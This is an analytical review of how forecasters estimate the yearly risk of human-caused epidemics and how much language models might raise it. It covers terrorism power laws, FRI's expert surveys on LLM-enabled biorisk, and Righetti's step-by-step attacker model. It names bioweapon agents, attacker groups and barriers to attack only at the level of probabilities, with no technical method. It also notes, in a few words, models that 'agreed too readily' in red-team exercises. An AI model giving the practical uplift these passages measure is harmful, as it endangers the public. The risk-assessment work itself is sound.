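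For attacks by states, however, the superforecasters' median was 0.15, close to the Jeffreys figure. Their medians for state and non-state attacks add up to 0.188, almost exactly the Jeffreys figure for attacks of all kinds. With either method, a forecaster still has to decide whether to treat state and non-state attacks as one category with no events or as two, and treating them separately doubles the total.

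There are good reasons to choose a lower probability than Laplace's rule gives. Before any data, the rule assumes a 50% chance of an attack each year, which hardly anyone would believe for an attack on this scale. Its estimate of 1.3% a year is also higher than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rough guess of 1% a year for biological warfare that kills thousands to tens of thousands of people.

A more basic problem is that neither method accounts for how many people an attack would kill. Nobody has killed a billion people with a biological weapon either, so the same calculation would give the same 1.3% for that. No suspected attack by a non-state actor has killed even 1,000 people, which again gives 0.18 to 0.35 expected attacks of that size by 2050. The superforecasters expected one, several times more than the simple priors suggest, but at 100,000 deaths they expected far fewer attacks than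 the priors suggest. They must have had some view about how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises.

### Estimating large attacks from smaller ones

That relationship can be estimated from terrorism in general. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) found that the sizes of terrorist attacks since 1968 roughly follow a power law, meaning that multiplying the size of an attack by a given number always divides its frequency by the same factor. City populations follow a similar pattern. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if human heights did too, with about the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very large values are much more common in it than in a bell curve.

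In a power law, the chance that an attack killing at least m people kills at least x is

(x / m)^(1 − α),

where α describes how quickly large attacks become rare. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimate α at 2.4 for attacks that kill at least ten people. Attacks with ten times as many deaths are then about 25 times rarer, because 10^1.4 is about 25.

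Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether an attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count, was a freak event. Their simplest calculation can be done by hand. The chance that an attack killing at least ten people kills at least 2,749 is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 0.04%. Their database has 994 attacks with at least ten deaths between 1968 and 2007, so the chance of at least one this large was

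1 − (1 − 0.000385)^994,

or about 32%.

For the main analysis, they removed the New York attack from the data and drew 10,000 new samples from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats. They fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities of an attack that large. The power law gave 30%, or 35% when they also estimated from the data where the tail begins. Two other heavy-tailed curves that fitted about as well gave 19% and 11%. The conclusion that such an attack was not a freak event holds for every choice of curve and tail, but the probability varies threefold.

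The choice of time period also affects how alarming the result sounds. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, points out that a probability of 11% to 35% over 40 years is about 1 in 100,000 per day.

When Clauset and Woodard separated attacks by weapon, they put the chance of a chemical or biological attack of this size over the 40 years at 2.3%, with a 90% interval from 0 to 8.5%. The figure for explosives was 37%. Chemical and biological attacks have a heavier tail, but there have been very few of them.

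The same power laws can be extended to 100,000 deaths, although Clauset and Woodard did not do this. The table compares the results with the simple priors and with the tournament medians for non-state attacks. The third row uses an α of 1.5, which Clauset and colleagues found for chemical and biological attacks, and assumes one attack a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance per year | Expected attacks, 2022–2050 |
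|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, no attacks in 77 years | 1.3% | 0.35 |
| Jeffreys prior, same record | 0.65% | 0.18 |
| Power law for chemical and biological terrorism | 0.32% | 0.09 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.14% | 0.038 |
| Power law for terrorism with any weapon, at the 2007 frequency of attacks | 0.04% | 0.012 |
| The same, at the average frequency for 1968–2007 | 0.006% | 0.002 |
| Biorisk experts' median | 0 | 0 |

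The superforecasters' figure is lower than the estimate based on chemical and biological attacks but at least three times higher than the estimates based on terrorism in general. If they started from the record of terrorism, they must have adjusted considerably upward for biological weapons.

Their forecasts for attacks killing 1,000 and 100,000 people support the same conclusion. The expected number of non-state attacks falls from 1 to 0.038, so attacks become about five times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. The factor is 25 for terrorism in general and about three for chemical and biological terrorism. For state attacks, the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2.6, which matches the figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie use for wars, perhaps by coincidence.

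### From 19 attacks to human extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the pattern much further, to attacks that could end humanity. With an α of 1.5, the chance that a biological attack causes more than x casualties is x^(−0.5). For 5 billion casualties, that is 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000. They assumed one attack a year and guessed that one in ten attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year.

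They made a similar estimate for war, using 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons cause one in ten of the worst wars, and that one in ten of those leads to extinction. This adds an extinction risk of 0.5 in a million a year.

Together, the two figures give a probability of about 0.015% by 2100, not far from the superforecasters' median of 0.01% for extinction from an engineered pathogen. The superforecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the calculation gets close to their answer using historical data.

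However, the data hardly support so precise an estimate. The α of 1.5 comes from only 19 chemical and biological attacks, and its standard error is 0.2. With an α of 1.3, the estimate for terrorism rises 87-fold, to almost 1% by 2100, which is the experts' median. With an α of 1.7, it falls by the same factor. The gap between superforecasters and experts is therefore no larger than the effect of changing α by one standard error.

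The 19 attacks are also a poor guide to contagious weapons. Sarin can't spread from person to person, and neither can anthrax or botulinum toxin under ordinary conditions. The largest attack, which used sarin in Tokyo, is recorded as causing about 5,000 casualties, a figure Clauset and colleagues acknowledge is too high. The casualty figures also combine deaths with injuries, so the third row of the table above overstates the risk of 100,000 deaths. All 19 attacks hurt or killed somebody, but the assumption of one attack a year comes from lists that include hoaxes and threats. The 19 attacks took place over about 38 years, and using that rate of one every two years would halve the estimate.

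The power law also may not hold for much larger attacks. Leaving out the New York attack, the deadliest event in Clauset and Woodard's data killed about 500 people, and 5 billion is ten million times that. Distributions that are nearly identical within the range of the data can give enormously different probabilities for events so far outside it. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) reports that fitting 111 types of distribution to historical deaths from terrorism and war gave astronomically low yearly probabilities of extinction.

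The apparent regularity may also come partly from mixing different kinds of attack. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) reports that the power law holds when attacks are separated by weapon or by the wealth of the target country, but not when they are separated by region or tactic. If the regularity depends on the mixture, it could change when the attackers or their methods change.

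### Whether the past rate still applies

All of these methods assume that the future will resemble the past. White illustrates the danger with assassinations of American presidents. In 1864 there had never been one, so someone relying on the historical rate would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. In 1902, someone relying on the rate over the previous 40 years would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but there was one. Laplace's rule would have done a little better in 1864. Given no assassinations in the 75 years since the first president took office, it yields an expected 0.5 or so over the next 40 years, which is still far too low.

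Biotechnology gives a more specific reason to distrust the past rate. Clancy describes a possible "time of perils" that begins when scientific advances sharply raise the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe. Clancy cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose 2014 book on barriers to bioweapons argues that the main obstacle has been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. If AI can supply much of the missing skill, the past absence of mass-casualty attacks reflects an obstacle that is going away. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept this criticism of their own models. They write that historical data leave out the main source of future risk, technology that could make advanced bioweapons available to many more people.

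One reply is that people have said this before. Righetti notes that specialists were discussing epidemic terrorism long before recent progress in AI, and cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave humanity roughly even odds of extinction, largely because of such technologies. A forecaster could reasonably treat these earlier alarms as a reference class and discount the latest one.

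But this reply works only if the earlier technologies removed the same obstacle that AI would. Cheaper DNA, for example, helps people who already know what to do with it. If a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stopped most would-be attackers, earlier advances could have left the risk low, while an AI that teaches that skill could raise it. The reply is much stronger against someone who merely says that biology is advancing quickly than against someone who can show that AI removes a particular obstacle.

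The other reply is that few people want to start an epidemic, however easy it becomes. Many of the tournament's forecasters argued along these lines, and what terrorist groups have spent supports their argument. Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Aum Shinrikyo spent many times more on weapons of mass destruction. A group that wants to kill a few thousand people has had cheaper and more reliable ways to do it than developing such weapons.

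Some groups have wanted much more than that. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list Aum, which sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, and R.I.S.E., which wanted to protect nature by killing most of humanity. Such groups are rare, but bombs and guns can't achieve their aims. The availability of other weapons would therefore do little to keep them from pursuing biological ones, and technical obstacles matter most.

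Motive and difficulty are also connected. Righetti reports that the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically hard and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. The small number of past attempts may therefore understate how many people would try if they expected to succeed. Suppose AI made an attempt five times as likely to work. The yearly risk would rise fivefold if the number of attempts stayed the same, and tenfold if the better odds also doubled the number of attempts. The risk would barely change if AI mostly helped people who had no wish to attack. Righetti's own estimates include a rise in attempts. Righetti assumes that capable AI coaching would double the share of science and engineering graduates who try to make a virus in a given year, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million, but would leave the share among people with laboratory doctorates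 unchanged at 0.3 per million.

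## The 2024–25 survey on language models and human-caused epidemics

AI could make the historical rate of attacks a less reliable guide to future risk by changing what people can do in a laboratory. Between December 2024 and February 2025, FRI asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was in 2028, and how their answers would change if language models turned out to have certain abilities. Bridget Williams, Luca Righetti, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

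### A more specialised panel

This panel knew more about laboratory work than the biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament, more than half of whom were graduate students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 78% of the new experts had a doctorate. The most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%). Twenty-seven people reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only, and eight in laboratory biology only.

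The experts FRI found at workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry more about AI than the average molecular biologist does. The faculty from leading laboratories may have partly offset this, since FRI approached them for their scientific standing.

### The risk before any assumption about AI

FRI asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. If the risk stayed at that level, there would be one such epidemic every 333 years on average, which works out to at least 300 deaths a year.

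The figure is about half the rate that the Jeffreys prior gives for attacks alone, based on 77 years without an attack. It is close to the 0.4% a year that comes from counting COVID-19 as 30% of a human-caused epidemic.

The 0.3% estimate for 2028 also falls between the two groups' answers in 2022. The superforecasters expected 0.188 attacks by 2050, which equals about 0.67% a year, and the biorisk experts' medians were zero. But the 2022 questions left out accidents and covered 28 years instead of one. A person who expects the risk to grow could give 0.3% for 2028 and a higher average for the whole period.

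The 0.3% figure comes from respondents' overall forecasts, which should already allow for the chance that AI helps someone cause an epidemic by 2028, so it is not an estimate of the risk without AI.

### What the respondents had to imagine

FRI then described thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a given level of ability, and asked respondents for the 2028 risk in each. They had to assume that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had shown this ability. That left about two years for people to start using it and for companies and governments to react.

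The scenario that drew the most attention assumed that an AI model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed to measure how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. Another assumed strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. FRI also asked respondents to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus.

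Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, told TIME that safety experts have long seen troubleshooting as a major obstacle for terrorist groups. The VCT is meant to measure the tacit knowledge that troubleshooting requires. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Donoughe's colleague Jasper Götting suggests that people call this knowledge tacit because they can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without long experience to connect them, whereas a language model can hold the facts without that experience.

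The table gives the experts' main medians.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Average interval if the risk stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

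Several other abilities raised the median by about as much as the VCT did, but these increases can't be added together. A respondent who gives 1.5% for each of two abilities hasn't estimated the risk if AI had both, and if the two usually occur together, that estimate might still be about 1.5%.

FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. With only 22 superforecasters, a small difference between the two groups' medians would mean little. In 2022, by contrast, the groups' median probabilities of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of 100.

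FRI's chart of the experts' forecasts includes 95% confidence intervals, but these show how precisely the survey measured the median, not how much the experts disagreed. With enough respondents, the interval would be narrow even if many experts said 0.01% and many others said 1%, as long as enough answered near the middle.

The respondents also answered questions about the steps leading to an attack, and Righetti reports their estimates of how long a lone attacker who wanted to cause an epidemic would keep working at it. The median estimates were roughly a 35% chance of continuing for at least three months, 15% for six months, 5% for a year and 1% for two years. Case studies of bomb plots and earlier biological crimes suggest more persistence, with 5% to 25% of plots lasting two years. Righetti suggests that the particular difficulty of making an epidemic weapon may put people off. If the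 respondents are right, AI would have to speed up the work a great deal to make a large difference, because most would-be attackers would otherwise stop within a few months.

### Reading a conditional forecast

A future where AI passes the test early would probably differ from the expected one in other ways too, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% does not necessarily mean that AI with a virologist's troubleshooting skill makes an epidemic five times as likely. TIME's headline said that today's AI could have that effect.

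An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI of every kind will advance quickly over the next few years, and a 90% chance that it will advance slowly. This person puts the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 2% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it is slow. Their overall forecast is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%.

Now suppose AI has a 90% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026 if progress is fast, and a 3% chance if it is slow. The total chance of a match is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 3%, or 11.7%. Fast progress accounts for 9 of those 11.7 percentage points, so if AI matches the virologists, there is a 77% chance that progress is fast. The forecast given a match is therefore

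0.77 × 2% + 0.23 × 0.1% = 1.56%.

The forecast has risen about fivefold, as the experts' median did, but in this example skill at virology troubleshooting has no effect on the risk. The forecaster learns from the match only that AI progress is probably fast. The extra danger could come from AI that helps plan an attack, better tools for designing proteins, or anything else that fast progress brings.

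Another forecaster might give the same two numbers for a purely causal reason, believing that many people would cause an epidemic if they could get their experiments to work, and that a model with this skill would let some of them succeed. Most respondents probably had both kinds of reason in mind, and readers can't tell from the two numbers alone how much each contributed.

The experts may have treated the test result partly as a sign of wider progress in AI. Their median forecast was slightly higher if AI matched the virologists on the VCT than if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, even though the second seems closer to an epidemic. However, the difference is only a quarter of a percentage point, which could be chance in a group of 46. Some experts may also have thought that the VCT covers skills useful for viruses more dangerous than influenza.

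A conditional forecast can also understate the effect of an ability, because respondents may expect a worrying test result to make companies restrict their models and governments tighten the rules. Their forecasts then already include that reaction, and the same ability would be more dangerous without it.

Another complication is that the overall forecast of 0.3% includes futures where AI passes the test. To compare passing with not passing, let q be the probability that AI matches the virologists by early 2026, and r the risk if it doesn't. Then

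0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r.

If the chance of an early match is 1%, the risk without one is 0.29%, and the risk with one is about five times as high. If the chance is 10%, the risk without a match is 0.17%, and the risk with one is nine times as high. So even as a comparison between futures with and without an early match, "fivefold" is right only for someone who thought such a match very unlikely.

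The Forecasting Research Institute has since used broader conditions. In the mid-2026 round of its regular panel on AI, it asked about several risks under scenarios of slow or rapid AI progress, which it says allows it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. These scenarios specify the general pace of AI progress, so respondents don't have to infer it from one test score. However, the forecasts can't show which part of the progress is dangerous, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release a particular model.

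### After AI passed the test

SecureBio reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team, although most respondents had not expected this until after 2030. The respondents did not know that Donoughe was testing AI models for this ability, so the result can't have influenced their conditional forecasts.

A respondent who learned only that AI had met the condition should have moved to the risk they had given for that case. But in practice people learn other things at the same time. The forecaster in the example would move to 1.56% on hearing the test result, then consider AI progress more generally. Evidence of fast progress would raise the estimate towards 2%, and evidence of slow progress would lower it towards 0.1%.

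The later survey on the laboratory trial gives a rough idea of what people thought once the result was public, since Parry and colleagues report that the trial's organisers first approached FRI in August 2025, four months after SecureBio's announcement. The median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question was a little broader. If people had applied the earlier conditional forecast, the median should have been nearer 1.5%.

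This is only indirect evidence that the fivefold rise was too large, because the later survey had a different mix of respondents. Some may not have heard about the test result, and others may have thought it important but started from a lower estimate. FRI told TIME that it planned to question the original experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as predicted. That would be a better check because it would compare each person's new forecast with their earlier answers.

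The size of the increase also seems to depend on the kind of evidence people are asked to imagine. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to suppose a future trial had found that language models made novices five times as successful at laboratory tasks, the median risk estimate only about doubled.

### Objections and replies

TIME urged caution about the numbers because very rare events are especially hard to forecast and the respondents had badly misjudged how fast AI was improving. Righetti's review of earlier research supports the point about rare events. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, noted that comparing forecasts of rare events with the past reveals little about how accurate the forecasts are. Researchers using similar models can also reach very different conclusions, as Bunn and Mueller did on nuclear terrorism.

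A wrong forecast of when AI will gain an ability doesn't directly discredit a forecast of the resulting risk, because the risk forecast assumes AI has the ability. But the error could matter indirectly. Someone who expected AI to match the virologists only in the 2030s may have pictured a much more advanced system than o3 when asked to imagine it happening by early 2026. Their 1.5% might then be reasonable for the system they pictured but too high for the one that passed.

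Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied to TIME that near-term AI abilities do seem able to raise the risk meaningfully. According to TIME, the researchers think the results as a whole point in a worrying direction, even if the exact numbers deserve some scepticism. That is fair, but the direction was the least surprising part of the results, since few people would expect more capable AI to make human-caused epidemics less likely, at least before anyone responds to it. The survey was informative mainly because it estimated the size of the increase, and these doubts apply to that estimate.

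The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. According to TIME, respondents gave their overall forecast and then said how it would change if AI passed the test. Someone who had just given a low number might feel some pressure to raise it after reading about a series of alarming abilities. Researchers could check this by asking one random group only for the overall forecast and another only for the conditional one.

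Other specialists question whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been too few biological attacks to tell whether knowledge or something else is the barrier. According to the article, American universities award almost 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament likewise argued that few people want to start an epidemic.

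One answer is that many biologists never attack anyone, which shows that skill rarely leads to violence but doesn't show how many violent people lack only the skill. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that an attacker faces several imperfect barriers, none of which would stop every attempt. Removing one barrier raises the risk less when the others are strong, while removing several can multiply it. On this view, an AI model passing the VCT would matter much more if AI could also help with the other steps.

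Experts also disagree about whom AI would help most. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed in early 2026 worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. Google and Anthropic had recently asked experts to try to get help with biological threats from their models. According to Transformer, the models in such exercises sped up experts' research but often confused novices, because the models agreed too readily, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement. This counts against a scenario about non-experts, but less against the VCT scenario, since a virologist can also use help with a failed experiment.

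### How much safeguards reduced the forecasts

FRI also asked how two sets of precautions by governments and companies would change the risk. Respondents again assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza.

One set of measures applied to the AI models. Governments would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, private. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its restrictions. Developers would also have to protect their models against jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse.

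The other set applied to companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to order. Major economies would require these companies to check customers' identities and screen for suspicious orders. These checks would work even against an attacker who had got around the restrictions on AI, since they would still need physical materials.

The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if 50% of non-experts could synthesise influenza, but 0.4% if both sets of measures were also in place. The added risk over the 0.3% baseline therefore fell from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, or by almost nine-tenths. If the two sets were equally effective and worked independently, each would have to prevent about two-thirds of the added risk to achieve this. The median also fell close to the baseline in the scenario where 10% of non-experts could synthesise influenza.

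The comparison with the baseline makes the result look slightly better than it is. Screening DNA orders would also stop some people who had no help from AI, so it should reduce the risk in every scenario. If screening alone would lower the baseline risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, then a risk of 0.4% with AI and all the safeguards would be twice the risk with screening but without such AI.

These forecasts are also conditional, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards. Countries that agree to make screening compulsory have probably improved their defences in other ways too, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are. But governments might act only after a serious scare, which would make the safeguards look less effective.

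The experts also assumed that the rules would be in force, but the United States had no DNA screening requirement in force when Transformer's article appeared in early 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. President Trump rescinded that order before the requirement took effect. He issued another that would have extended the requirement to researchers without federal funding, but the deadline passed with no new rules issued. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

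## Estimating the risk step by step, from AI capability to epidemic

Each of FRI's respondents gave a single number for the risk of a human-caused epidemic, so it is hard to tell why they disagreed. One might think that thousands of people could start an epidemic but almost none want to, while another thinks the reverse. Forecasters can show such differences by estimating each step towards an epidemic separately and multiplying the results.

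Engineers developed this method for nuclear power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a catastrophic reactor accident into smaller failures and estimated a probability for each. In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson described a similar chain of steps for biological attacks, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method would be useful for AI because companies' safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do, but not on the harm that would follow. A chain of steps connects capabilities to harm and shows where more testing would reduce the uncertainty most.

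Righetti, writing for the AI governance institute GovAI, applied the method to one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a contagious virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a tenth of the threshold in FRI's survey.

### One pass through the calculation

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups by training. The central estimates below come from the report's discussion of each step, and the fourth and sixth rows are products of other rows.

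| Step | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science or engineering degree | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those whom nothing else would stop | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do it | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
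| Expected attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The last row adds up to about 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. About three-quarters of them come from the smallest group, the biologists. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.0077 × 20%, or 0.15%. An average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, so the expected toll is about 3,800 deaths a year.

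Righetti's own totals are 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, and 2,000 deaths a year, with a range from 146 to 35,000. The death total differs from the product of the single numbers because it is the median of 100,000 simulated results, each calculated by drawing a value for every input from its range and multiplying them. The 2.5 million appears to be an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of Righetti's range for the death toll is only 1 million.

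The report's summary table lists slightly different inputs, which multiply to 0.17% instead of 0.15%. It also labels the third row as the share of attackers caught or stopped, but the figures are for those who get through.

### Finding comparisons for steps without precedent

No lone attacker has caused an epidemic, so nobody can count how often such attempts succeed. Righetti instead looked for a reference class for each step, compared it with FRI's survey and interviews with specialists, and chose a number by judgement.

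In a 2024 assessment, 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of laboratory success and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. FRI's survey implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biologists with doctorates. Righetti also borrowed error rates from other skilled work. If each of a procedure's 14 difficult steps carries a 3% chance of a mistake, as in surgery, the chance of making none is 0.97^14, or about 65%. Righetti used such figures only as a rough check, because surgeons are trained and supervised and a lone attacker may be neither.

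The next step covers everything outside the laboratory work that could stop an attacker, including the police. In a database of terrorist plots, 10 of 48 individuals who tried to obtain a biological weapon succeeded, or 21%. Righetti used plots against American presidents as a lower limit (2 of 32 injured their target) and sophisticated robberies as an upper limit (18 of 23 succeeded). These comparisons suggested about a 20% chance of success for beginners in general. People who had already managed the laboratory work would probably be more capable than average, so Righetti raised the figure to 50% in the text but 26% in the table. Using 50% would raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to about 0.19%.

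Willingness to attack was the hardest step to estimate. Righetti asked which past attackers would plausibly have chosen an epidemic if they could have caused one, and found about two cases among science graduates in 30 years, or roughly 0.01 per million people a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate presidents gave about 0.1 per million. FRI's respondents gave much higher rates, from 1 to 100 per million for biologists, and Righetti suspected that some had misread the question.

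Applied to everyone in the first row of the table, the chosen rates imply that two or three people a year begin a serious attempt, defined as at least a month of work. That would be about 80 attempts in 30 years, nearly all of them failures. Public records show far fewer. Righetti argues that the records miss many cases. For the poison ricin, they show about one American case every three years, while some specialists believe the true number is over ten a year. Still, an appendix to the same report gives a rate of one person in a billion per year, which is 10 to 30 times lower than the table's rates for people without a biology doctorate.

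The 20% chance of an epidemic combines three guesses, which multiply to 16%: a 40% chance that a suitable pathogen is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Righetti gave FRI's survey little weight here because both experts and superforecasters split into two camps on whether a suitable pathogen is already known. Righetti also withheld some of the reasoning for security reasons.

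The estimated death toll is based on natural epidemics. Most of the historical estimates that Righetti compared put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that killed over 100 million lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. FRI's respondents, especially the experts, thought a human-caused epidemic was far less likely to reach that size than the historical record suggests.

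### Which steps carry the uncertainty

For biologists with doctorates, the top of Righetti's 90% range is ten times the bottom for the number of people, ten times for laboratory success, 2.5 times for avoiding being stopped, and 100 times for willingness. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, so the combined range is narrower than the product of all four. The rule for multiplied quantities is to take the logarithm of each ratio, square it, add up the squares and take the square root:

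√(1² + 1² + 0.4² + 2²) ≈ 2.5.

A logarithm of 2.5 corresponds to a ratio of about 300, which matches Righetti's range for attacks by this group, 0.02% to 6% a year. Willingness accounts for 4 of the 6.16 under the square root, or about two-thirds of the uncertainty. The death toll also has a hundredfold range, so the estimate of deaths is even less certain than the estimate of risk.

Further research will help with some steps more than others. Laboratory trials can measure how far beginners get, but not how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti thinks governments with secret records of foiled plots might be able to narrow the range of estimates for that number.

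### What two AI abilities would change

Righetti then supposed that AI had crossed two thresholds. The first is that a randomised trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. The second is that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel chosen by the US national security community rates as satisfactory, at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 exercise.

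The laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates, from 20% to 40% for biologists, and to 1% for other people. Righetti also doubles the share of science graduates and other people who try. The share of capable people who avoid being stopped stays the same because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI would help these people plan, but those who pass the laboratory step would be less exceptional than before.

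Multiplying the steps again gives a yearly risk of 1.1%. Righetti's simulation gives 1.05%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, and 14,000 expected deaths a year. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups less likely to attack. Science graduates now account for about 60% of the attacks, up from 20%.

Much of the increase depends on the assumption about willingness. If AI raised only the chance of success, the same multiplication would give about 0.7%. In Righetti's simulations, raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one per million alone leaves them below 33,000. Doing both brings them above 100,000.

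In a more severe scenario, AI also helps find a pathogen comparable to the virus that causes COVID-19. The yearly risk rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because Righetti assumes a much deadlier epidemic.

### What the reviewers answered

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti picked experts whose published views differed, while FRI recommended superforecasters who had given good answers in its survey. The reviewers read a draft, gave a range for each step, saw the overall answer their ranges implied, and could then give a different one. They also saw a summary of one another's reasoning and could revise their answers.

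| Median estimate | Risk per year, before AI crosses the thresholds | Risk per year, after | Deaths per year, before | Deaths per year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Righetti shows the superforecasters' overall medians only in charts, but the table implies limits on them. If the pooled figures are the medians of all 11 answers, at least six reviewers put the initial risk at 0.1% or less. At most three of them were experts, because a fourth would have pulled the experts' median below 0.2%. So at least three of the five superforecasters answered 0.1% or less, which means their median was also 0.1% or less. By the same reasoning, their median estimate of deaths was at most 2,000 before AI crosses the thresholds and at least 8,000 afterwards.

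The superforecasters therefore expected AI to multiply the deaths at least fourfold, while the experts' median rose by less than half. This would surprise someone who thinks of superforecasters as the group that discounts AI. The superforecasters also gave higher rates of willingness than Righetti did, about three times higher for science graduates. But the two groups had only five and six people, so one or two different answers could have changed the pattern.

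Everyone had read Righetti's numbers before answering, so their agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it seems. Individual answers also varied far more than the medians did, and on some steps two reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another expected it to have a stronger effect than most people do. Three thought it too speculative to raise the estimate for willingness in the AI scenario.

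### Multiplying guesses about people who adapt

One reviewer complained that the process would compound any errors and said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through." Independent errors partly cancel out, but a shared bias compounds, so someone who overestimates each of the six quantities by half will get an answer about 11 times too high.

Righetti was more worried about a bias in the other direction. People who estimate a long chain of steps often forget that each probability should assume success at all the earlier ones. Suppose 1% of beginners succeed in the laboratory and 20% of all beginners would avoid being stopped. Multiplying gives 0.2%, but if the successful 1% are unusually capable and have a 50% chance of avoiding being stopped, the right answer is 0.5%. Righetti therefore adjusted the estimate for that step upwards and also asked reviewers for an overall estimate. Five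 reviewers doubted that the step was worth estimating, and one comment was that it was too intertwined with laboratory success to separate.

Jackson and colleagues describe a more formal solution, a Bayesian network, which specifies how the probability of each step depends on the others. But experts must then supply many more numbers, including how likely one thing is under several combinations of others, and they may not have well-founded views on these. Righetti preferred a simple model that readers could alter in an online calculator.

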